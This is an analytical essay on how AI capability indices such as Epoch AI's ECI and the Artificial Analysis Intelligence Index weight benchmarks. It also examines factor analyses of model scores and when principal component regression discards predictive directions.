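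Epoch AI writes that a 10-point jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should "in theory" be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the ECI's intervals. The objection is fair, because the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, and another S-shaped curve would treat them differently. The data limits the choice of curve somewhat, because one scale has to fit dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty, but this works only if all the benchmarks have curves of the same form.

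### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the sum of squared differences between actual and expected scores, plus a small penalty on large values. Without a penalty, the best-fitting capability for a model with only perfect scores would be infinite. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. On the data used for the fit, R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues say the difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less certain and probably too high, because so few models do well on them that most scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

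In 2026 Epoch AI replaced this method with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for every parameter instead of a single best value. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the advantages are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The change probably dates from the middle of the year or later, since *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* already built on Barry's version in the summer and a critic still called the index "newly Bayesian" in November.

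The published ECI is now the mean of a model's plausible values, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The error bars in the original paper instead showed how far a model's estimated capability could move before the total error of the fit rose by 5%.

The equation for the expected score, μ, stayed the same, but the assumption about noise changed. Least squares treats a gap of 5 points as equally bad anywhere on the scale. The Bayesian version assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with

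standard deviation = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, which the fit estimates. It equals the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 4.4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used the older public code, supports this change. It assumed constant noise and reports that this fitted badly at the ends of the curves, where scores tended to vary less than in the middle.

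A beta distribution with these settings cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips all scores to between 0.001 and 0.999. It also includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9, but it then uses all of that model's scores. A future model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would have no ECI until evaluators ran it on harder tests.

The Bayesian version also requires every slope to be positive. A benchmark on which better models did worse could not get a negative weight, only a nearly flat curve. Positive weights are therefore an assumption in the current ECI, whereas in PCA positive weights on the first component are a finding, although a weak one.

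### Weights that nobody sets

To find out how much a benchmark matters to a model's ECI, hold the curves fixed and let only the model's capability vary. Write s for its actual score on a benchmark. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero, and ignoring the small penalty, gives

Σ g(s − μ) = 0, where g = αμ(1 − μ)

The sum runs over the model's benchmarks. Each gap between actual and expected score counts in proportion to g, so g is the benchmark's pull on this model. It is also the steepness of the curve at the model's capability, or how much the expected score rises for one more ECI point. Here is the pull of Epoch AI's two examples at two levels of capability:

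| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
| Pull g at ECI 145.4 | 0.020 | 0.053 |
| Expected score at ECI 165 | 83% | 98% |
| Pull g at ECI 165 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

ARC-AGI has more weight than WeirdML for models with ECI scores between about 134 and 157, and 2.6 times as much at a score of 145.4. WeirdML has more weight below that range, where models fail most ARC-AGI puzzles, and above it, with 3.4 times the weight of ARC-AGI at a score of 165.

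If a model has scores only on ARC-AGI and WeirdML and its estimated capability is 145.4, one extra percentage point on ARC-AGI raises the estimate by 0.17, and one on WeirdML raises it by 0.06. At 165, the increases are 0.23 and 0.81. The estimate is more sensitive to both scores at 165 because the curves relating score to capability are flatter there, so the same gain in score implies a larger gain in capability.

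The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures different skills at different capability levels. With the grid-puzzle and machine-learning coding tests, a mid-level model would raise its ECI mainly by solving grid puzzles, and a strong model mainly by writing machine-learning code. Both gains appear as ECI points. PCA has the advantage of using the same weights for every model, so a forecaster can list and dispute them.

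A benchmark is most informative about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's own level. Epoch AI's statement that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability is therefore true only for strong models. Two figures in *A benchmark is a sensor* imply that the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has a difficulty of about 162 and a slope of about 0.20. This tier has about a fortieth of WeirdML's influence on the capability estimate for a model at 130, because such a model should score almost zero whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than estimated.

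The benchmark slopes in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depend on how well the benchmarks agree. Epoch AI describes the ECI as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry "the most signal", but signal here means what a benchmark has in common with the rest of the pool. A benchmark unrelated to the others would have almost no effect on the index.

### Why near-perfect scores now count for more

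Under the beta distribution, a gap counts for more where the expected noise is smaller. A good approximation, except very close to 0% and 100%, is to divide g by the variance of the score:

αμ(1 − μ) / (4σ_b²μ(1 − μ)) = α / (4σ_b²)

In the Bayesian version, the term μ(1 − μ) cancels, so a percentage point on a nearly saturated test affects a model's estimated capability about as much as one in the middle of the scale. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy, a percentage point on ARC-AGI has 2.6 times the effect of one on WeirdML at capability levels of both 145.4 and 165. But at 165, ARC-AGI scores should vary much less than WeirdML scores, so the two benchmarks have a similar influence on a model at that level. The Bayesian version therefore weakens the reversal, but a benchmark's influence still depends somewhat on the model's level.

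The noise level now also matters. If WeirdML were half as noisy as ARC-AGI, its pull would quadruple and exceed ARC-AGI's despite its shallower slope. Giving noisier benchmarks less weight seems sensible when the noise comes from having few questions. But the fit estimates σ_b from the scatter around the curve, which includes both noise and distinctive skill, as e does in a factor model, so it also gives less weight to benchmarks that measure something distinctive.

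The current ECI's new assumption, that noise shrinks as scores approach 100%, makes high scores look much more precise. Assuming constant noise, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a model scoring 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath has an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a model scoring 95% has an ECI of 176 ± 4. Under the new assumption, the margin at 95% is only about 1.7.

The approximation fails very close to 100%, where the beta distribution depends on the logarithm of the share of wrong answers. On a test with 50 questions, going from 25 right answers to 26 raises the logit of the score by 0.08. Going from 49 to 50 would raise it from 3.9 to infinity, but Epoch AI clips the score at 0.999, which has a logit of 6.9. Even with clipping, the last question changes the logit about 38 times as much as the 26th does, and the size of that change depends on the clipping limit, which the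 scores don't determine.

Tim H made this criticism in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (17 November 2026). The LessWrong post linking to the analysis had no comments, so Epoch AI had not replied there.

A small calculation shows how the sensitivity arises. Suppose a model scores 100% on ARC-AGI and exactly what a model at ECI 165 should score on WeirdML, about 83%. Hold both curves fixed and set the noise level of both tests to 0.1, the value on which Epoch AI centres its prior. The best-fitting ECI is then:

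| Perfect scores clipped to | Least squares | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 165.1 | 163.1 |
| 0.999 (Epoch AI's choice) | 165.3 | 165.7 |
| 0.9999 | 165.3 | 167.4 |

Under least squares, the choice of limit barely matters, because limits of 0.99 and 0.9999 give estimates less than one point apart. But under the beta distribution, the same change moves the estimate by more than 4 points, a fifth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The effect on the published ECI is probably smaller for most models, since they have more than two scores and a full refit would also adjust the curves. However, a leading model may well have perfect scores on several old tests, and clipping affects all of them in the same direction. Scores of 0% on very hard tests raise the same problem.

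Counting right answers would avoid the problem, because the probability of getting every question right is well defined for any expected score and differs, as it should, between 50 questions and 5,000. But Epoch AI would need the number of questions behind every score, and some of its inputs, such as METR's time horizons, are not shares of right answers.

### How the pool of benchmarks affects the index

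Since the weights depend on the pool of benchmarks, adding or splitting a benchmark changes them. Suppose WeirdML is split into two halves, reported as separate benchmarks with the same curve. Its errors then appear twice in the least-squares sum, which doubles its weight. If a model with an ECI of 145.4 scores 10 points above expectation on WeirdML and exactly as expected on ARC-AGI, its ECI rises by about 0.6 when WeirdML is one benchmark and by about 1.1 when it is two. The Bayesian fit corrects for this only partly. If the halves have noisier scores because they have fewer questions, each gets a larger σ_b and less weight. But if most of the scatter comes from a skill that both halves test, each half is as noisy as the whole was, and the skill gets double weight. The interval around the ECI also becomes too narrow, because the fit treats the halves as independent evidence.

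According to Epoch AI, its pool includes several pairs of related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and CL-bench and CL-bench Life. FrontierMath appears four times because each of its two groups of difficulty tiers has an old and a new version. If a model has results on both versions, only the new one counts, so each model has at most two FrontierMath scores. There are good reasons to include a harder successor to a saturating test, and the two tests may not both strongly affect the same model's score if their difficulties are far apart. Still, the number of related tests in the pool reflects which benchmarks researchers found interesting to build. The pool has grown from 38 benchmarks in the original paper to 59, and it now produces scores for 264 models.

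How Epoch AI rescales scores also affects the weights. It sets random guessing to zero on multiple-choice tests and the highest achievable score to 1 on tests with known mistakes. About 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of the old FrontierMath had errors, so Epoch AI divides those scores by 0.57. A raw score of 50% becomes 88%, and each point of noise in the raw score becomes 1.75 points.

Like Burnham, Epoch AI takes a model's best result on each benchmark across settings, to capture the upper end of its capabilities. This favours models that evaluators ran in many settings. If four settings are equally good and differ only by independent noise, the best of the four results will average about one standard deviation above the true level, compared with about half for the best of two.

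Cherry-picking can also bias the index. Of the 59 benchmarks, 14 use scores reported by developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI acknowledges this and, to reduce the bias, relies on its own evaluations and on independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. The 14 are mostly older tests such as GSM8K and HellaSwag, so the risk is probably greatest for older models, which have few other scores. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which independent testing does not correct. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI may understate how far those models are behind proprietary ones.

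Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code for the ECI, so forecasters can merge related benchmarks or drop the developers' own scores and check whether their conclusion still holds. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Fixed weights: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses its weights in advance. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%:

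| Category | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories. Its total, 26.0, is the plain average of these scores. One more point on Terminal-Bench adds 0.1 to the index for any model, weak or strong. Splitting a test in two would change nothing unless Artificial Analysis also changed the weights.

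The published category weights can also understate how much of the index tests coding and command-line work. Terminal-Bench-Science is in the science category, but its tasks, like those in Terminal-Bench, require a model to work through a computer's command line. These two benchmarks and FrontierCode, where models change the code of real software, make up 40% of the index, while the coding category makes up only 25%.

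AA-Briefcase tests models on long office projects. Much of its grading compares two models' work on the same task, and the results become an Elo rating rather than a percentage of correct answers. To convert this rating to a score, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points to the evaluation score on a 100-point scale and, at the evaluation's official weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of the same lead without changing the official weight. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so later comparisons do not change old totals.

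A weighted average requires a score for every model on every test, whereas the ECI can place a model that has been run on only a few. Artificial Analysis gets these scores by running the tests itself under standard conditions, which also avoids cherry-picked results. However, it has to replace tests as they saturate, and its formula doesn't put the old and new averages on a common scale. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, which used a new edition of Terminal-Bench and added AutomationBench-AA. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led that version with a score of 53. That score isn't comparable to a 53 on version 5.0.1, so a forecaster who wants a long trend needs scores for old and new models on the same version.

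Fixed weights can also keep a skill that a fitted index would mostly drop. In the Artificial Analysis index, 5% of the score depends on how rarely a model gives a false answer when it does not know the right one, measured with the factual questions in AA-Omniscience. If this measure were unrelated to the other scores, the ECI's method would give it a nearly flat curve and very little influence. The Artificial Analysis index would still give it 5%, because that weight reflects a judgment that the skill matters.

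## What the first component measures

The ECI gives each model one capability value, and in Burnham's PCA, one component explains about half the variance in benchmark scores. Both methods work because models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. This correlation could arise because models have a general ability that helps with every task, because newer and larger models do better at everything, or because developers improve many separate skills at the same time. The reason matters for forecasting because the correlation may not last if developers change what they work on.

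### How many factors researchers have found

Factor analyses of benchmark scores have found between one and seven factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) each found one dominant factor. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor and six smaller factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used PCA to follow the first component over time.

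Some of these analyses are exploratory, meaning they estimate every loading from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which benchmarks may load on which factors, then tests how well that pattern reproduces the correlations.

| Study | Models | Scores | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Exploratory, with correlated factors | Three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
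| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | Confirmatory | General factor with 65.6%, plus a factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Exploratory | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance (41% after a logit transform) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Exploratory | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores, out of 39 | 5 benchmarks, out of 14 | PCA | One component with 90% |
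| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Single questions from 6 benchmarks | Confirmatory | General factor plus one factor per benchmark, chosen by fit rather than share of variance |

The difference between three factors and one is smaller than it looks. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and reasoning correlated with language modelling at 0.22. In a PCA of the three factors, the first component would explain 60% of their variance. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, which implies a first component that explains about 58% of the tasks' variance. The tasks therefore shared much of their variance, and the rotation divided this shared variance among the three factors.

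The choice of tests also affects how many factors appear. Four of the 27 tasks tested raw language modelling, mostly how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text. These four produced the language modelling factor, which probably would not have appeared without them. Haznitrama and colleagues chose ten benchmarks widely accepted as measures of model intelligence, and all ten had loadings above 0.76. Krakauer used only five benchmarks, which have ten correlations between them, enough to estimate two factors at most.

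The models also differ from study to study. Burnell and colleagues had barely more models than tasks, and their three factors fitted poorly. The CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.70, and researchers normally want at least 0.90. The studies with thousands of models all used the Open LLM Leaderboard, where anyone could submit a model with public weights. Many submissions were slightly altered copies of a few originals. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and had only 591 left after removing near-duplicates. They had hoped to find factors from a theory of human abilities, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit.

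Even data on thousands of models do not show which factor structure is correct. Hardy and colleagues tested how well each structure separated right answers from wrong ones on held-out data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their preferred structure scored 0.95 and a single general factor scored 0.90. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also scored 0.95, so the case for a general factor depends on how well it reproduces the correlations between benchmarks. The more flexible structures could still fit well when they reassigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is weak evidence that each benchmark measures a separate skill.

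So the studies agree better on a large common part than on the number of factors.

### Release dates as a hidden common factor

Calendar time can create a dominant first component even if there is no general ability. Suppose that a model's release date accounts for 80% of the variance on each of ten benchmarks, and that the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Every pair then correlates at 0.8, and the first component explains 82% of the variance. If an analyst subtracts the time trend from each benchmark, the remaining scores are uncorrelated and the first component explains only 10%, the same as every other component. With only 20 models, chance correlations would raise its share to about a quarter.

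The problem is much worse for AI models than for people, because AI models are successive versions of products, each designed to beat the last. In human intelligence testing, where the test-takers are not related in this way, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer.

Time also affects how to interpret the small gap between Epoch AI's median correlations, which are 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. At first sight, the gap suggests that a benchmark's category hardly matters. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and kept only 15 or 17 of them (it gives both numbers) so that every pair had at least five models in common.

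If most of the agreement between benchmarks comes from release dates, removing that trend widens the gap between correlations within and across categories. Suppose release date accounts for 60% of the variance on every benchmark. Treating the medians as ordinary correlations, subtracting the trend leaves 0.19 of shared variance out of 0.40 within categories, a correlation of 0.48, and 0.08 out of 0.40 across categories, a correlation of 0.20. The category would then matter a great deal for comparing models released at the same time. The 60% is only an assumption, but Epoch AI names METR's time horizons and FrontierMath as two benchmarks whose high correlations are partly due to long time ranges.

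Krakauer measured the effect of time by fitting a straight-line trend in release date to the scores on each benchmark. The trend accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and between 47% and 72% on the other three benchmarks. After these trends were subtracted, the first component's share of the variance across the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairwise correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71. With 19 models and five benchmarks, unrelated scores would put that share above 41% only one time in twenty. Time inflates the first component here, but it does not account for all of it.

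The 77% could overestimate general ability, because subtracting a straight line does not remove shared changes in the pace of progress, and models released at the same time still differ in size and training budget. It could also be an underestimate, because if models have a general ability that has grown steadily, subtracting the trend removes that growth. The adjusted figure is most useful as a measure of how strongly benchmark scores correlate among models of the same age. A forecaster who already knows the release dates can learn only from that remaining correlation.

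### One period at a time

Another way to limit the effect of time is to analyse each period separately. Krakauer did this with two sets of benchmarks, the smaller of which leaves out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
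| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 64% (4 models) | |

Krakauer concludes that general ability dominated while developers were all scaling up similar models and weakened once they began to specialise. Data from the last period cannot support this, as Krakauer partly concedes. With four models and four benchmarks, random scores would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance. With three models, as in the earliest period, the figure would be roughly 70%.

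The fall from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods is better evidence, but still weak. It corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.72. With seven models, a single correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.95, and averaging ten correlations narrows it only a little because they all come from the same seven models. Krakauer argues that time cannot explain the fall, since scores show little trend within a six-month period. But the period with the higher figure lasted 13 months, and scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by about 34 points a year over the whole sample, so some of the 92% probably reflects a time trend.

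Krakauer also removed the first component from all 19 models' scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs in which improving one skill weakens another. However, removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself. If five benchmarks all correlate equally, it leaves every pair with a correlation of exactly −1/4, regardless of how the models were made.

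Only departures from that value are informative. The remaining correlation was 0.59 between GPQA Diamond and MATH, and −0.80 between GPQA Diamond and GSM8K. This could reflect a real difference between deep reasoning and routine calculation. It could also be a difficulty factor, since GPQA Diamond and MATH are harder than GSM8K and saturated later.

### Model size

Model size can have the same effect as time. The models that Burnell and colleagues studied ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. Where the amount of training text was known, it varied only about twofold. The logarithm of size correlated at 0.70 with the comprehension factor, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Kearns reports that size explained 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

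Kearns suspected that dominant factors were largely substitutes for size. To check, Kearns fitted a curve for each subtask's score against the number of parameters and analysed what was left:

| | Before removing size | After removing size |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| First eigenvalue, as a share of the total | 62% | 49% |
| Factors kept by parallel analysis | 5 | 6 |

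When Kearns removed the effect of model size, some pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated, but a good deal of agreement remained. The remaining agreement may reflect general ability or other features that vary between models of equal size, such as the amount and quality of training data. Training compute would be a better control than size alone, because it grows with both model size and the amount of data. Kearns did not also remove the effect of release date, and Krakauer removed release date but not size, so neither result shows how much agreement would remain after removing both.

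Hardy and colleagues estimated the effect of model size on the general factor and on each benchmark factor separately. After they controlled for how developers had tuned the models and who had submitted them, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 on its own scale. The same increase raised the MMLU-Pro factor, which mostly reflects knowledge, by 0.52. For the other five benchmark factors, the effect was between −0.08 and 0.13. Size seems to improve performance on most of these tests mainly through the general factor.

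The general factor also ranked the best models differently from the leaderboard. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Forecasters usually care most about the very best models, whose positions depended most on the method.

It is unclear whether analysts should remove size at all. If larger models are better at everything because size gives them more general ability, removing it discards part of what the analyst wanted to measure. Release date, by contrast, is only a proxy for larger budgets, better methods and more training data, which may have improved one ability or many.

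### A deep ability or many separate ones

In the Epoch AI post on "Claudiness", Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Benchmark scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers do the work to provide them.

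AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks. Burnham thinks benchmark scores would look roughly the same in either world.

Krakauer reviews a version of this dispute that psychologists had a century ago. Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied that they would also arise if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Suppose each benchmark uses a random 60% of a very large number of small, independent skills. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.6, and the first component of ten benchmarks explains 64% of the variance, although no skill is general. Such overlap is plausible for AI benchmarks, since many require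 a model to read long instructions, write code or keep track of intermediate steps.

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when developers change their priorities:

| Change | If the common ability is deep | If it is contingent |
|---|---|---|
| A developer moves its effort from maths to coding | Maths keeps improving along with coding | Coding speeds up and maths stalls |
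| Evaluators publish a test of a skill nobody trained for | The usual leaders do best | The ranking has little to do with the index |
| A developer trains a model for one profession | The model also improves elsewhere | The gains stay within that profession |

A composite index may not distinguish a deep world from a contingent one. Suppose a developer's models have been gaining 10 points a year on both maths and coding, and the developer then moves all its maths effort to coding. In a deep world both might still gain 10 points, while in a contingent world coding might gain 20 and maths nothing. The average rises by 10 points either way, but a forecast of maths scores based on it would be badly wrong in the contingent world.

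Some uses of an index don't require choosing between the explanations. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators can measure generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, without assuming an underlying trait called intelligence. This is reasonable for describing existing models. But anyone who extrapolates the index to a new skill, or to a time when developers have other priorities, assumes something about why the scores rose together.

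### Evidence for each explanation

Burnham regards "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. Much of this spending would seem unnecessary if one ability governed everything. However, it is not decisive either, because training in one industry's environment could improve models at many other tasks.

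Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Making models larger mostly raised the general factor, as expected if that factor were deep. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, affected the factors much less evenly. It was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the factor for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and a fall of 1.03 in the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The general factor fell by 0.22.

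Burnell and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in older models. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with their reasoning factor and at −0.50 with their language modelling factor. Neither study assigned the tuning at random, so developers may have tuned models that already differed in other ways. The estimate for MuSR also varied a good deal between samples of questions. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can only improve all capabilities together.

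### How training for tests changes the correlations

Developers often train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks. This can raise or lower the correlations between benchmarks, depending on which developers do it and for which benchmarks.

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first component explains 73% of the variance. If half the developers, strong and weak alike, then train for two of the benchmarks and gain two standard deviations on both, the correlation between those two rises to 0.85, while their correlation with each of the other eight falls to 0.49. A factor analysis might well treat the pair as a separate skill, although all they have in common is that the same developers trained for them.

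Suppose instead that the developers of the more capable half of the models can afford to train for all ten benchmarks and gain one standard deviation on each. If capability follows a normal distribution, every correlation rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and the first component's share of the variance rises from 73% to 86%. The analyst would see a stronger general factor, but part of it would now measure which developers had the money to prepare for tests. If those developers later stopped preparing for some of the benchmarks, the correlations would fall.

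Burnham therefore proposes testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, and checking whether the results correlate with general capability. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual.

Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this with three psychological tests adapted for AI models. The tests were visual or symbolic pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and card sorting under rules that change without warning. Across ten models, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which fits the deep explanation. But scores on the visual pattern puzzles correlated with that average at only 0.09. If that figure is also based on all ten models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be close to the median that Epoch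 AI found between benchmarks of different kinds, or it could be negative.

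## When the discarded directions hold the outcome

Haznitrama and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores on their visual pattern puzzles and the average of 11 standard benchmarks. That finding concerns only one direction, the plain average. A different weighting of the same 11 scores might predict the puzzle scores well, but a forecaster who keeps only the first component would never find it. If we know how each benchmark correlates with an outcome, we can calculate how much each discarded component would have improved the prediction.

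### R² component by component

Take p standardised benchmarks and an outcome with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Write c for the list of the benchmarks' correlations with the outcome, v for the weights of one component and λ for its variance. The covariance between the component and the outcome is the weighted sum of the benchmarks' correlations, v′c. The component has a standard deviation of √λ and the outcome has one of 1, so the correlation between them is v′c/√λ. The square of this correlation is the share of the outcome's variance that the component accounts for. Since the components are uncorrelated with each other, these shares add up to the R² of a regression on all the benchmarks:

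R² = Σ (v′c)² / λ

Principal component regression predicts an outcome from the first few components, so it keeps only the first few terms of this sum. PCA orders the terms by λ, which depends only on the benchmarks. But the size of a term also depends on c, which PCA doesn't use, so the last term can be the largest.

### Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.9

Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.9, and the outcome correlates at 0.8 with A and 0.5 with B. The first component is the average of the two and the second is their difference:

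| | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on A and B | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Variance λ | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of benchmark variance | 95% | 5% |
| v′c | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Contribution to R² | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The Kaiser criterion and the 70% rule would both drop the difference, although it predicts the outcome as well as the first component, the average, does. A regression on both benchmarks has an R² of 0.89, and the average and the difference each account for about half of that. Benchmark A alone has an R² of 0.64, so it predicts the outcome better than the average does.

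For example, suppose A consists of repairs to large software projects, B consists of short programming puzzles, and the outcome is how much programmers will pay for a model. Both scores mostly reflect general programming skill, so they rise and fall together. Subtracting B from A cancels the general skill and leaves whatever is particular to large projects. Models differ only slightly in this respect, but those differences correlate strongly with what programmers will pay. This is possible because a correlation does not depend on how widely the scores are spread.

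Two models with the same average score can have very different predicted outcomes. If one scores 1.3 on A and 0.7 on B (in standard deviations) and another scores 0.7 on A and 1.3 on B, both average 1.0. The regression predicts an outcome of 1.6 for the first, which is better at large projects, and −0.2 for the second, because its weights are 1.84 on A and −1.16 on B. The weight on B is negative even though B correlates positively with the outcome, because among models with the same score on A, a higher score on B means that more of the A score came from general skill. An index that doesn't allow negative weights could do no better here than ignore B.

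Principal component regression can also fail completely. If the outcome correlated at 0.2 with A and −0.2 with B, the difference would contribute 0.80 and the average nothing. The same happens with any number of benchmarks when their correlations with the outcome are proportional to the weights of the last component. An analyst who examined each benchmark separately would probably dismiss them all as weak predictors.

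### A dispute among statisticians

By the early 1980s, several textbooks and papers recommended choosing components for a regression by their variance alone. Mosteller and Tukey thought that the small ones were unlikely to matter because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, replied with four counterexamples:

| Outcome or field | Predictors | Small component that mattered | Its share of the variance |
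|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 9 | Eighth | 0.06% |
| Start of the monsoon | 10 | Tenth | Under 1% |
| Economics | 6 | Fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | 3 | Third | 0.4% |

The airport example has the same structure as A and B. The predictors were the air temperature, the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour) and the sea temperature. Air temperature and dew point usually rise and fall together, so PCA puts their sum in a large component and their difference in a small one. But the difference was easily the most important predictor, because it measures humidity, which cloud height depends on.

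Any one of these four examples is enough to show that a small component can matter, without assuming anything about how predictors and outcomes usually relate. Jolliffe suspected that such cases were rather common, but four examples collected to make the point cannot establish that.

Artemiou and Li (2009), in *On Principal Components and Regression*, started from the opposite observation, that in practice outcomes often correlate strongly with the leading components, although there seems to be no logical reason why they should. They assumed that the correlations among the predictors are random, with every direction equally likely to have the largest variance, and that the outcome depends linearly on the predictors, with random coefficients drawn independently of those correlations. They proved that, under these assumptions, the component with the larger variance in any pair has a better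 than even chance of correlating more strongly with the outcome.

Jones and Artemiou (2020), in *On principal components regression with hilbertian predictors*, review this result and a later one by Ni, who assumed that the list of coefficients is equally likely to point in any direction. The chance that component i correlates at least as strongly with the outcome as the smaller component j is then

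(2/π) arctan √(λᵢ/λⱼ)

For A and B, whose components have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, this gives the first component an 86% chance of being a better predictor than the discarded one. For ten benchmarks that all correlate at about 0.7, the first component has an 87% chance of predicting better than any one of the other nine components, but only about a 71% chance of predicting better than all of them.

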